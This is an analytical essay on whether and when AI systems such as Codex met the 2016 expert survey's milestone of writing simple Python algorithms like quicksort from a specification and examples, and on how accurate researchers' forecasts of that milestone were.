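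Austin and colleagues published one program that comes very close to the survey's example. The prompt asked for a Python function that sorts a list by merge sort, another standard method, and gave three unsorted lists with their sorted versions. The model's function splits the list in half, calls itself on each half, and merges the two sorted halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of their first items. It is about twenty lines long, and its variables have sensible names such as "left", "right" and "merged". The program proves that a language model could write a classic sorting algorithm in readable Python by August 2021, but because the team selected it as an illustration, it doesn't show how often the model would succeed.

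## Did Codex meet the milestone as it was worded?

By July 2021 Codex could write short, readable Python for simple algorithms, so it satisfied the main sentence of the Python milestone. The milestone also requires that the system be "given only" a specification and some examples. Codex met this condition, or came very close, if it applies only to what the system receives when someone sets it the task. If the condition also covers what the system learned from beforehand, Codex failed, because its training data almost certainly included many quicksort programs.

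### Concise, efficient and readable

HumanEval does not score code on any of the three adjectives. Chen and colleagues argued that programmers judge code by whether it works. In test-driven development, for example, a team writes the tests first and counts the program as finished when it passes them. Readers can judge the style of Codex's programs only by reading the ones Chen and colleagues printed.

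Codex's correct programs are mostly neat. One adds up the odd numbers in a list's even positions. Codex wrote it in one line that most Python programmers could follow, while a beginner would probably write a loop of five or six lines. A longer program, which undoes a rearrangement of text, has a comment explaining each step. Codex took those comments and most of the program's structure from the function in the prompt that does the rearranging.

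The team chose these examples, so they show Codex at its best. Still, readability was probably the easiest of the three requirements for Codex, which had learned by imitating code people wrote for each other.

Efficiency is more doubtful, since many of Codex's workable solutions to APPS problems ran too slowly. Quicksort is a favourable case, though, because a model can write an efficient version by reproducing the one in textbooks. Even that version is slow if the pivot is always the first number and the list is already in order. Every split then leaves all the remaining numbers on one side, so the running time grows with the square of the list's length. The survey doesn't specify whether such a program would count as efficient.

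### Which algorithms, and how often?

The milestone's wording is "simple algorithms like quicksort", so one memorised program would not be enough. HumanEval covers a range of simple tasks, but none of its problems specifies quicksort, and its tests could not distinguish quicksort from any other sorting program.

Nobody seems to have tested Codex on the survey's exact inputs, which leave out the algorithm's name. The closest published evidence from 2021 is the merge sort program that Google's model wrote, but the prompt for that program named the algorithm.

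Codex solved fewer than a third of the HumanEval problems at the first attempt. The milestone sets no success rate, though this would be a poor result if it required reliability. Unreliability is also less of a problem for this specification, because a computer can easily check whether a list is sorted. A system could write 100 programs, run each on some random lists, and throw away any that left numbers out of order or lost some. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one of the 100 worked.

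Unlike pass@100, this method needs no hidden tests. The system could also check that the program was a quicksort by comparing the program's intermediate lists with those in the examples. A milestone counts as "feasible" if a well-funded lab could meet it in less than a year, and such a lab could surely have built this checker around Codex in that time.

### What "given only" might limit

On the loose reading, "given only" describes the prompt. The system may have been trained on anything, but during the task it receives only the definition of a sorted list and the examples.

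On the strict reading, the phrase covers all the data the system has ever received, including in training. When Codex wrote a sorting program, nobody could tell whether it had worked out the method or reproduced it from its training data.

The strict reading is impossible to satisfy if taken literally. A system given only a definition and some lists of numbers would have no way to learn Python, and the obvious source is other people's programs. A sensible version of the strict reading would therefore allow Python code for other algorithms but exclude quicksort, and perhaps every other sorting method. That would make the milestone a test of whether AI can rediscover an algorithm.

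### The disagreement over how to score it

Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, judged which of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey AI had achieved by February 2023. He counted ten, including the Python milestone, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15.

Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts, who had commented on a draft, disagreed and felt strongly that language models should not count for this milestone. Codex had trained on open-source code that included quicksort, so it had received far more than a specification and some examples.

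In reply, Levermore argued that "given" describes the task the system faces after training. He thought the survey's authors would have written "trained only on" if they had wanted to restrict training. He pointed to the StarCraft item, which describes a system that can beat the best players at least half the time, "given a video of the screen". Such a system could presumably train on other material if it used only the video during a match. He said he was unsure and open to persuasion.

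The StarCraft comparison shows that "given" can refer to the inputs during a task. But that item doesn't include the word "only", and a video of the screen is obviously something a player watches during a match. Other items on the list that Grace and colleagues published use similar words differently:

| Item | Wording | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | "given a video of the screen" | What the system sees during a match |
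| Translating speech in a new language | "given only" subtitled films in that language | What the system learns the language from |
| Sorting very long lists | "without being given the form of the solution" | Training data |
| Go | "training only on" as many games as the best players have played | Training data |
| Python milestone | "given only" a specification and examples | Disputed |

The Go item supports Levermore, because it uses the word "training" where training is meant. The other two items support Stein-Perlman. The translation item shares the phrase "given only" with the Python milestone, and there the phrase must refer to learning material, because the next sentence makes an exception for training data in other languages.

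The sorting item is even more relevant because, under its notes, training on stack traces counts as a way of learning about the form of the solution. Training data therefore counts as something a system is "given". A finished quicksort program reveals much more of the solution than a stack trace does.

Stein-Perlman has the slightly better case on the wording alone, at least for the version of the strict reading that permits other algorithms, but the item's purpose favours Levermore. Implementing an algorithm usually means turning a known method into code. The item's explanation is that the system should write a program that sorts, "rather than just being able to sort lists", with no mention of inventing anything.

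How the respondents understood the question also matters, because the forecasts are theirs. The survey took about 12 minutes, so few of them can have thought for long about the word "given". In 2016 nobody had trained a large language model on most of the world's public code, and the problem may not have occurred to the people who wrote the question either. Stein-Perlman did not co-write the 2016 paper, so his view is an informed interpretation and not a record of what its writers intended.

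### Other people's verdicts

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander dates the Python milestone to 2021. He doesn't name the system that met it, but the year fits Codex. He describes the grading as hard and subjective, and reports that the poker milestone was the only one on which all three of his judges agreed.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives later dates: AI could perhaps write simple Python code in 2023 and definitely could by 2024. It does not describe a test. These dates are hard to reconcile with the programs published in 2021 if one good program is enough to meet the milestone. They make more sense if the system has to handle many simple tasks reliably, which Codex did not.

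Both verdicts shorten the milestone to writing Python code and so leave out the "given only" condition, which Levermore and Stein-Perlman disagreed about.

### Working out a program from examples

Even the loose reading requires the system to infer the method from examples, which most coding tests don't require. Researchers call this programming by example, and Excel's Flash Fill is a familiar product that does it.

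Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many programs, but quicksort's intermediate stages help a lot in narrowing them down. With the front number as pivot, one step of quicksort turns 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 into 1, 2, 3, 5, 4. Bubble sort, a slower method that swaps neighbours when they are in the wrong order, produces 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 after one pass. A model that already knew both methods could tell them apart from this one example. The example doesn't show whether quicksort picked 3 as the pivot because it comes first or because it is the middle value, but a second list would.

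There seems to be no published test with intermediate stages of this kind. Existing tests show only inputs and finished outputs, and language models were at first bad at them. Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, found that models with only general training did poorly, but that further training on similar problems helped greatly. For tasks on lists of numbers, they started with 50 problems, had a language model invent many more, ran the invented programs to get their outputs, and trained a coding model to infer each program from its examples.

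The resulting model beat GPT-4 and the best search-based systems on list problems, but it almost never found the right program at the first attempt. It had to generate tens or hundreds of programs, which took a few minutes on one graphics processor, and discard those that contradicted the examples. It was also weaker on unfamiliar kinds of problems. In text editing, its accuracy was 76% when it was trained on problems similar to the test problems and 59% when it was trained on a different, easier collection.

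This result helps date the milestone because "feasible" covers systems that a lab could have built but didn't. In 2021 OpenAI already had recorded inputs and outputs for about 40,000 functions, the kind of data this training needs. Within a year, it could probably have trained a version of Codex to write programs from examples. How well that version would have worked is uncertain, since Li and Ellis started from a newer model.

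*CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) was a broader test. It took 1,114 Python functions from HumanEval, APPS and Google's benchmark of basic problems, and removed their descriptions. The model was given ten examples of what a hidden function did. It could then try its own inputs, up to a total of 30 examples, and could submit a program up to twice to a tool that searched for inputs on which the program and the hidden function differed.

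| Model | Function's name hidden | Function's name shown |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 52.7% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3% | 49.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.8% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o | 28.7% | 37.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 13.7% | 19.3% |

The names help because they often reveal what the function is for, as "is_palindrome" does. In the Python milestone, the model doesn't see the name, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. But many of these functions are much more obscure than quicksort, and some come from programming competitions. A model that fails to identify an obscure competition function from ten examples might still recognise sorting.

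In November 2026, *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) improved on these results for most of the six small open models it tested. Its method has the model write many candidate programs, groups those that behave alike, and asks for the output of the input that would best distinguish the groups. The best model's score rose from 29.9% to 41.5%. A common failure was overconfidence, in that the behaviour to which a model gave the highest probability was correct far less often than its probabilities implied.

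None of these figures measures what the strongest models of late 2026 can do, because Chan and Cotterell tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters, and the models Wei and colleagues compared date from early 2025 or earlier.

### Writing an algorithm the system has never seen

Testing the strict reading is harder, because it requires a capable system whose training data did not include the algorithm. The usual precautions against contamination don't ensure this. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark from 2024, records each contest problem's release date, so researchers can limit a test to problems published after a model's training data ends. This prevents the model from reproducing a memorized answer to a particular problem but, as with HumanEval's hand-written problems, the solution may still use an algorithm that was in the training data, such as quicksort.

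One alternative is to train a model on text from before computers existed. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model, about the size of the largest Codex, on English text published before 1931. They and their collaborators then showed such models a few Python functions and gave them HumanEval problems, with 100 attempts at each.

The models solved some of the problems, though far fewer than similar models trained on the modern web. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the functions in the prompt. In the best example, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoder by copying the function and changing a plus sign to a minus.

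This is the closest anyone has come to a literal test of the strict reading, and the model fell well short of writing quicksort. The result may underestimate what is possible, because the old text came from scanned pages full of errors, which made learning much less efficient. The filtering was also imperfect, so the model knew some details of the Second World War. Even so, the results suggest that Codex owed most of its ability to the code in its training data.

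Another approach is to make a model forget an algorithm and test whether it can reinvent it. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, did this with 20 well-known algorithms and three open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. They used a procedure called unlearning, which trained each model to give readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm. Then they gave it a programming problem whose time limit matched the algorithm's speed. The model could run code, submit a program and try again after a failure.

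Without hints, at least one of the models recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms, and none of them recovered the other nine. The two models that reason at length before answering did well on several famous methods:

| Algorithm | What it does | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane's | Finds the stretch of a list with the largest sum | 96% | 98% |
| Huffman's | Compresses data by giving common symbols short codes | 94% | 99% |
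| Dijkstra's | Finds the shortest routes through a network | 56% | 88% |
| Euclid's | Finds the largest number that divides two others | 38% | 38% |
| Strassen's | Multiplies grids of numbers faster than the school method | 0% | 0% |

Quicksort was not one of the 20. Its central idea is short, and the algorithms that the models recovered also tended to have simple ideas, so my guess is that a model would probably have a fair chance of rediscovering it.

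These percentages could be too high or too low. Unlearning does not remove everything, so some successes may rely on what the model retained of the algorithm. Unlearning can also damage a model's other abilities. After the team removed one algorithm from Gemma, the model's score on a mathematics contest fell from 82% to 46%. This damage does not explain all the failures, because both reasoning models could write at least one working program for every algorithm when given step-by-step instructions.

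Zhao and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment that shows how much models depend on memory. They left four models' knowledge intact but stopped them from writing the algorithm's name as they worked. Success rates fell by an average of 23 percentage points, but the models still solved 92.5% of the algorithms at least once, down from 98.8%, so they rarely needed the name to find a solution.

Some systems have found sorting programs without learning from human code. Google DeepMind's AlphaDev, described in *Nature* in June 2023, treated programming as a game in which each move added one instruction for the processor. It earned rewards for programs that sorted numbers correctly and quickly. Its routine for sorting three numbers used 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. Programmers added its routines to a widely used C++ library.

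AlphaDev learned by trial and error, so it meets the part of the strict reading that Codex fails, but it doesn't meet the rest of the milestone. Its programs are in assembly language, which is hard for people to read. The best-known ones sort only three, four or five numbers, whereas quicksort handles lists of any length. Library versions of quicksort can use such routines to sort very short lists.

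Zhao and colleagues point to more recent systems that have gone beyond rediscovery. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use language models to write and improve programs, and have found algorithms that outperform the best human designs on some problems. They can't have memorised these algorithms, because nobody had written them before. Both systems had already learned quicksort and thousands of other methods, so they don't formally satisfy the strict reading, but their results make it hard to believe that AI could produce quicksort only by copying it.

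### The candidate dates

To settle the strict reading, someone would have to train a strong model on code with every sorting algorithm removed. Zhao and colleagues considered training models on code without their own 20 algorithms, but judged it too expensive. The strict version of the milestone may therefore have been feasible for years without anyone demonstrating it.

July 2021 is the best single date to compare with the forecasts. The main sentence of the item asks for code, which is probably what most respondents pictured. Earlier models had also written some correct Python, but Codex did so more than twice as often as the best of those that Chen and colleagues tested on HumanEval. Someone who prefers another reading can choose a different date:

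| Reading of the milestone | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Loose, dated by when a lab could have built the system within a year | Mid-2020 or earlier | OpenAI had finished Codex by July 2021 |
| Loose, dated by the publication of Codex | July 2021 | Codex's HumanEval results; Alexander also gives 2021 |
| Loose, with a printed example of a classic sorting algorithm | August 2021 | The merge sort program by Google's model |
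| Loose, dated by when someone checked | By February 2023 | Levermore |
| Dependable on simple Python tasks | 2023 or 2024 | 80,000 Hours, on the most natural interpretation of its verdict |
| Python for list problems, inferred from examples without a name or description | By June 2024 | Li and Ellis |
| No human code in training, but without the requirement for readable Python | June 2023 | AlphaDev, for very short lists |
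| Strict, with readable Python and no quicksort in the training data | No demonstration by December 2026 | The nearest tests are those by Levine and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues |

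## How many years before the forecasts did it arrive?

Codex arrived about three years before the date usually quoted from the 2016 survey, and about five years before the middle respondent's date. Both gaps assume that Codex met the survey's Python milestone in July 2021. They are smaller if the milestone requires dependable code. If the training data must not contain quicksort, nobody has demonstrated the milestone yet, and the forecasts look too early.

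The 2016 survey ran from May 3 to June 28, so its midpoint was the end of May. Adding the aggregate forecast of 8.2 years gives August 2024, or 2024.6 as a decimal. OpenAI described Codex in July 2021, or 2021.5, which is 3.1 years sooner. The same subtraction for the other candidate dates and forecasts gives:

| Date of the milestone | Aggregate forecast (August 2024) | Raw median (mid-2026) | Median-parameters date (mid-2031) |
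|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2020, if a lab could by then have built Codex within a year | 4.1 years early | 5.9 years early | 10.9 years early |
| July 2021, when OpenAI described Codex | 3.1 years early | 4.9 years early | 9.9 years early |
| Mid-2023, for dependable code on a generous view | 1.1 years early | 2.9 years early | 7.9 years early |
| Mid-2024, for dependable code on a cautious view | 0.1 years early | 1.9 years early | 6.9 years early |
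| Not demonstrated by December 2026 (strict reading) | At least 2.3 years late | At least 0.5 years late | Not yet due |

The error is large relative to the expected wait. Codex arrived after 5.1 years, which is 62% of the 8.2 years in the aggregate forecast and about half of the raw median of ten years.

The top row takes "feasible" literally, which adds a year to every gap.

The two rows for dependable code use the dates from 80,000 Hours. If dependable code arrived in mid-2024, the aggregate forecast is off by about a month. That is partly luck, since nobody can date "dependable" to the month, and the raw median is still almost two years too late.

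The bottom row is the least certain because a lab may have been able to meet the strict version years ago but not tried. In that case, the forecasts were not too early.

The people Zhang and colleagues surveyed in 2019 missed by more, although they answered less than two years before Codex. Their 50% date of 2027 or 2028 was six to seven years too late. They were forecasting when somebody would make such a system public, so their answers can be compared directly with July 2021, without adjusting for feasibility. Those who gave probabilities gave median answers of 8% within one year and 40% within five. A straight line between these points gives a chance of about 14% by July 2021. Those who gave years thought it even less likely, with a median of five years for a 10% chance.

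### The later surveys made a different kind of error

The 2022 aggregate of about 2027 is six years after Codex, and the 2023 aggregate of about 2025 is roughly four years after it. Putting these figures in the same table as the 2016 forecasts would be misleading, because respondents in 2016 had to guess what researchers would invent. If Codex counts, the correct answer in 2022 to "how many years until this is feasible?" was zero, and respondents only had to know what OpenAI had published the year before.

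The six-year gap for 2022 therefore consists of about one year that had already passed since Codex and about five more that respondents expected to wait. Only the five years are their error. For 2023, the error is about two years. The 2023 respondents did much better on this measure than those in 2016, but their task was far easier because they were describing the present.

The later surveys contain forecasts only if the milestone came after them. If the milestone is dependable code, reached in mid-2024, the 2022 respondents predicted a date about three years too late and the 2023 respondents one about a year too late.

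### How surprising was 2021?

In the 2016 survey, respondents who gave years had median answers of 3, 10 and 20 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI writing code from specifications. Codex came 5.1 years after the survey, so the chance of it arriving that soon, based on those medians, was between 10% and 50%. A straight line between those two points gives 22%.

The gamma curve for the same three answers, with k of about 2.3 and θ of about 4.9 years, gives a similar chance by July 2021:

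F(5.1) = 1/(Γ(2.3) × 4.9²·³) × ∫₀⁵·¹ x¹·³ e^(−x/4.9) dx ≈ 0.20

The same curve gives 14% by mid-2020, 34% by mid-2023, 40% by mid-2024 and 55% by December 2026. These respondents had not practically ruled out any of the candidate dates.

An outcome that was given a 20% chance doesn't refute the forecast when it happens. If a weather forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should rain on about 20 of them, and 100 dry days would be stronger evidence against the forecasts than one rainy day. Similarly, if researchers gave many tasks a 20% chance of being feasible by 2021 and none of them was, their forecasts would have been too optimistic.

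The early arrival is still some evidence that the researchers underestimated the pace of progress. Suppose a rival forecaster halved all their waiting times, to 1.5, 5 and 10 years. The milestone had about a 6.5% chance of arriving in 2021 on the researchers' curve and about 11% on the rival's. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two curves should end up about 64% confident in the faster one. The rival's curve also gave a higher chance of arrival in 2018 or 2019, when the milestone didn't come, and this limits the strength of the evidence.

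The figure of 20% describes only the group that gave years. Other ways of using the 2016 answers give quite different results:

| Answers used | Chance by July 2021 |
|---|---|
| All 36 people, median-parameters method | About 9% |
| Raw medians of the 17 people who gave years | About 20% |
| Raw medians of the 19 people who gave probabilities | About 32% |
| All 36 people, average of their curves | About 35% |

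The figures for all 36 people are interpolated from the dates Zhang and colleagues report for a 25%, 50% and 75% chance. The third row is less reliable than the second because the people who gave probabilities did so only for 10, 20 and 50 years, so the data barely constrain the gamma curve before the ten-year mark.

The average of the curves gives a 50% chance by August 2024, the date usually quoted, which is three years after Codex arrived in July 2021. The same average gives a 25% chance by early 2019 and a 75% chance by mid-2036. Codex arrived well within that range, so by this measure it was hardly surprising. The three-year miss sounds worse when people quote only the 50% date.

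### Some respondents were right

The individual answers in 2016 varied so widely that some were too early, some too late and some about right. Codex came about four years later than the person who gave a 50% chance within one year had predicted, and about 20 years earlier than the person who gave 25 years had. At least five of the 17 people who gave years answered five or less, and a five-year answer means mid-2021, within weeks of Codex.

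At least 13 of the 17 thought there was a 10% chance or better of having the technology within five years of the survey, which is about when it arrived.

A few people were badly wrong. At least one person gave a 90% chance within two years, but nothing published by 2018 came close. In the other group, at least one gave a 0% chance within ten years. If Codex counts, bad luck can't explain that error, because a 0% chance rules the event out.

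### The other 31 tasks

If researchers generally underestimated AI, many of the other tasks in the 2016 survey should also have come early. Levermore checked all 32 tasks in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. He allowed a year between a task becoming feasible and a lab demonstrating it, so he compared what labs had demonstrated by then with what researchers had expected to be feasible within 5.5 years. For the forecasts, he used the raw medians of the respondents who gave years.

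By his estimate, the researchers expected about nine of the tasks, and he judged that labs had achieved ten. Sorting his verdicts by how likely the researchers thought each task was gives:

| Chance researchers gave | Tasks | Expected number achieved | Number achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 3.9 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 4.4 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Total | 32 | 9.4 | 10 |

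Python is one of the six successes in the second row. The researchers thought each of those 20 tasks would probably take longer, but their probabilities implied that about four would be feasible by then. They slightly underestimated the number of feasible tasks in this group and slightly overestimated it in the group below, but a difference of a couple of tasks means little with numbers this small.

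Levermore also calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for the researchers' forecasts. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of each event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% earns 0.25.

He then tested whether they would have done better by expecting faster or slower progress. Dividing all their predicted waiting times by 1.2 worsened the score to 0.24, and dividing by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. Multiplying them by 1.2 worsened it to 0.25. Expecting faster progress would have improved the forecast for Python, but doing so for all 32 tasks would have made the forecasts less accurate overall.

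His scoring is rough because he used the lower probability when a date fell between two of the researchers' answers. Python therefore counts as a 10% forecast and adds 0.81 to the total before averaging. The gamma curve gives 23% at 5.5 years, which would add only 0.59.

Some of the verdicts are also debatable. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), another copy of the analysis, Levermore says he changed his mind about two tasks after publication, which moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21. One reader thought ChatGPT could already write a good high-school history essay. Another asked a history teacher to mark one, and it got 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high grade. In Levermore's scoring, the researchers' forecast for this task was 10%, so counting it as achieved would worsen their score from 0.21 to about 0.24.

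Zhang and colleagues did a similar count for the start of 2022, using a smaller set of the 2016 milestones. They simulated the forecasts 10,000 times, which gave an average of 3.9 milestones achieved by then, with a 95% range of one to seven. They counted two, and adding the Python milestone, which they left out, would make three. That is slightly slower progress than forecast, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

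### Was coding special?

Levermore concluded that text generation and coding had progressed faster than the researchers expected, while robotics and game playing had progressed more slowly. His count of achieved tasks mostly supports this. Labs had achieved all three tasks about answering questions, two of which had a median forecast of ten years. They had achieved none of the three robotics tasks: folding laundry, assembling LEGO and winning a 5-kilometre race. Of the seven game-playing tasks, they had achieved only poker, although the median respondent expected four of the seven within five years.

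Zhang and colleagues credit Agent57, a DeepMind system from March 2020, with beating the human benchmark on Atari games. They count the Atari milestone as achieved, but Levermore does not. The raw median forecast for Atari was ten years, the same as for Python. If Zhang and colleagues are right, the Atari milestone arrived about six years early and beat its forecast by more than Python did.

There is even less evidence for coding, because Python was the only one of the 32 tasks that required a system to write a program. Levermore's finding that coding came early therefore restates the Python result and adds no independent support for it.

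### Why one item can't show a general bias

Only 36 people forecast the Python milestone, too few to estimate precisely what the whole field believed about it. The field's median date could have been anywhere from 2021 to 2031, so Codex could have arrived anywhere from zero to ten years before it.

The ten-year forecast may also not reflect anything specific to code. Ten years was the raw median for 15 of the 32 tasks, including LEGO assembly and pop songs, and respondents seem to have often given it for tasks that sounded hard but possible. By Levermore's count, six of those 15 had arrived by early 2023. The Python forecast looks like a striking failure of foresight partly because people picked it out after the task had been achieved. There is no sign that progress on LEGO assembly, which had the same median, outran the forecast.

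Counting early and late arrivals before tasks reach their forecast dates makes researchers look too cautious about those tasks. In February 2023, for example, a task forecast for 2026 could already have arrived early, but it couldn't yet be late. Even so, Alexander found that the 2016 forecasts didn't lean either way, with six dates too early and six too late.

Stronger evidence of general underestimation would have to come from many separate forecasts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes one possible example from 2021, when forecasters predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by June 2022. Progress was much faster than they predicted. But they were different people forecasting test scores about a year ahead, so we can learn little from their mistake about the ten-year judgments of 2016.

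Adding up milestones also exaggerates the amount of independent evidence, because large language models produced many of the early arrivals. Alexander's judges credited ChatGPT alone with five. A researcher who failed to foresee these models would have been wrong about writing Python, answering open-ended questions and several other tasks, but might have judged the rest of AI quite well.

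## Why did researchers in 2022 and 2023 still place the milestone in the future?

In the summer of 2022, a year after OpenAI described Codex, researchers' combined answers still put the Python milestone about five years away. In October 2023, seven months after OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4, they still put it about two years away. The most likely explanation is that many people gave quick, round answers to a question that implied no AI had done the task yet, and the survey's method may then have turned disagreement about whether AI had already done it into a future date.

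Grace and colleagues kept every task from 2016, including any they considered finished, but respondents could not have known this. In the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts asked "How many years until you think the following AI tasks will be feasible" and gave no option for "already". Several tasks also kept their old background notes, including one that described what deep networks "currently" needed and cited papers from 2015. A respondent could reasonably have thought the list was of things AI could not yet do.

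Doubt about whether Codex met the wording doesn't fully explain the late dates. Respondents had to give the number of years until a 10% chance as well as a 50% chance, so anyone who thought there was a 10% chance that Codex qualified should have put zero for the first. Alexander counted nine tasks that AI had achieved by mid-2023, three of them before the 2022 survey opened. For eight of the nine, the 2022 respondents had given less than a 10% chance that AI would succeed that early. So for at least two of the three tasks achieved before the survey, the typical respondent thought it very unlikely that AI could already do them.

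### The "given only" condition

Someone who thought the condition ruled out training on quicksort programs would have been right to give a future date. But if this reading caused the late dates, respondents should have done better on finished tasks that don't have the condition. Alexander's tables include two:

| Task | Achieved | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
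| Group images of unfamiliar kinds of object | 2021 | Mid-2020 | 2025 |
| Write simple Python from a specification | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |

In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professional players, including a World Series of Poker champion, at Texas hold 'em. The 2016 respondents had predicted that year. In 2022 a new group of researchers predicted that the same task was still five years away. The 2023 respondents also gave it a future date, the fifth-earliest of the 39 tasks.

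Neither comparison is perfect. Pluribus played separate hands, each starting with a full stack of chips, whereas stacks in the World Series grow and shrink over a long tournament. The image task has its own rule about training data and sets no level of accuracy. Still, strict reading could explain all three dates only if respondents were equally strict about three quite different tasks.

Python's place at the top of the 2023 list is further evidence against the strict reading. That ranking makes sense if people were thinking of ordinary coding, but it would be strange if most of them were imagining a machine that reinvents quicksort without having been shown it.

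The organisers may know more about how respondents understood the item. The 2022 questionnaire has an optional box for comments on how they interpreted the tasks. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* that the team also had test respondents talk through the questions aloud. She doesn't report how anyone interpreted "given only".

### Reluctance to answer "zero"

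Alexander suggests that respondents may have found it so odd to be asked when AI would do a task it could already do that they assumed they had misunderstood the question. A few did answer zero, so that answer was possible, but others may have known about Codex and still hesitated to give it.

He tested this idea with tasks that AI had not publicly achieved when the survey took place. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months after the survey closed, and his judges credited it with five of the tasks. Nobody could have suspected a trick there, yet the respondents' dates were just as late:

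| Task credited to ChatGPT | Wait given in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Sort lists much longer than those in training | 5 years |
| Answer simple factual questions | 4 years |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 5 years |
| Answer questions with no settled answer | 10 years |
| Explain a program's moves in a game | 9 years |

Respondents expected to wait three years for Python, three for images and five for poker, although all three tasks were already finished. They therefore gave late dates whether or not a task was already done, and we can explain those dates without assuming that respondents were reluctant to write zero.

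But the test is weaker than it looks. The two tasks about factual questions require the system to have "found the answers on the internet", and ChatGPT couldn't search the web when it came out, so a strict judge would have rejected both. Under the survey's definition of "feasible", the right answer was also zero for anything ChatGPT could do, since OpenAI evidently needed less than a year to build it.

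Errors of the same size can also come from different mistakes, so reluctance to write zero could still have affected the Python answers. On the ChatGPT tasks, people failed to foresee a product that OpenAI had not released, while on the Python task they overlooked or discounted a system that OpenAI had described a year earlier.

### Habit and round numbers

The writer Charles Platt observed that people tend to predict transformative AI in about 30 years, whenever they make the forecast. Alexander thinks something similar may happen with smaller tasks. A forecaster with no detailed view picks a number of years that sounds reasonable for something hard but possible, and the same number still sounds reasonable six years later. The same method could therefore look accurate in 2016 and foolish in 2022.

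If people always gave the same distance, every date should have moved six years later between the two surveys. If they had a fixed calendar date in mind, it shouldn't have moved at all. The median movement was three years, exactly halfway. (The mean was only about one year, because three tasks moved much earlier. The date for proving publishable theorems, for example, came forward by 29 years.)

Python doesn't follow this pattern. In Alexander's tables, its date moved one year earlier, from 2026 to 2025, so the wait shrank from ten years to three. His 2016 dates match the raw medians in Levermore (2023) for all but one of the 32 tasks, so his 2025 date for Python is very probably a raw median too. The aggregate date moved about two and a half years later, but a habit of always predicting the same wait would have moved it six years later.

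Many of the medians in the tables are round numbers. The most common median wait was ten years in 2016, for 15 tasks, and five years in 2022, for 16 tasks. Of the 15 tasks with a ten-year median in 2016, eight dropped to five years, three stayed at ten, and the Python task fell the furthest.

In 2016, the expected wait was six years or less for nine other tasks. In 2022, it was exactly five years for five of those nine, including poker. The expected wait for poker had grown from three years to five, even though the poker AI Pluribus had come out in between. "Five years" looks like the default answer in 2022 for anything difficult but not outlandish, which explains the poker date better than it explains the Python one.

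Grace and colleagues found that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the predicted dates for the 32 repeated tasks moved earlier by an average of one year. If respondents had simply kept placing each task the same number of years away, the dates would have moved about 15 months later. They evidently responded to something that happened during the year of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The best test would follow the same people over time, but too few people forecast Python twice. About 45 of the 2022 respondents had also answered in 2016. Each survey gave them four random tasks out of 32, so each person had a 1 in 64 chance of getting Python both times, and the expected number who did is less than one. Zhang and colleagues found six such people with their 2019 survey, which is still too few.

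### What respondents knew about coding systems

The AI experts surveyed were not necessarily experts in AI that writes code. The survey went to researchers who had published at general machine learning conferences, and Alexander points out that many of them worked on things like computer vision or robot arms. Many may never have tried Codex by the summer of 2022. GitHub put Copilot on general sale only that June, while the survey was open.

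Ignorance would explain why the forecast date for the Python task had moved earlier by 2023, after ChatGPT made it widely known that a language model could write code. It would also explain the poker date, since few researchers follow poker programs. It explains the image task less well, because respondents still put that task three years away even though image recognition was a central subject at these conferences.

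By October 2023, anyone who published in AI must have heard that chatbots could write short Python programs, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation for why researchers still placed the milestone two years away.

The surveys included a question about respondents' main areas of research, so it should be possible to test this explanation by comparing those who work on language models with everyone else. If ignorance mattered in 2022, the language researchers should have given earlier dates. There would be few of them, since at most about 90 people forecast the Python task that year. Grace and colleagues compare forecasts for this task by conference, which is a poor guide to whether someone had used Codex.

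### Curves that start at zero

Even a respondent who was certain that AI could already write quicksort had trouble getting this into the results. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the natural answers were 0, 0 and 0 years. Because every gamma curve starts at zero, the quantity that the fitting procedure tries to minimise is always the same:

(0 − 0.1)² + (0 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.9)² = 1.07

All curves fit these answers equally badly, so the procedure has no basis for choosing one. Grace and colleagues describe a rule for people who answered "never", but none for people who answered "already". Typing "2021" into the 2023 survey would not have helped, because the team treated such entries as calendar years and subtracted the year of the survey, which gives a wait of minus two years.

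The results may have left out people who typed words instead of a number. In 2023, the team excluded only 95 of 17,793 answers across all the timing questions for lacking a numerical year, so this can't have happened often.

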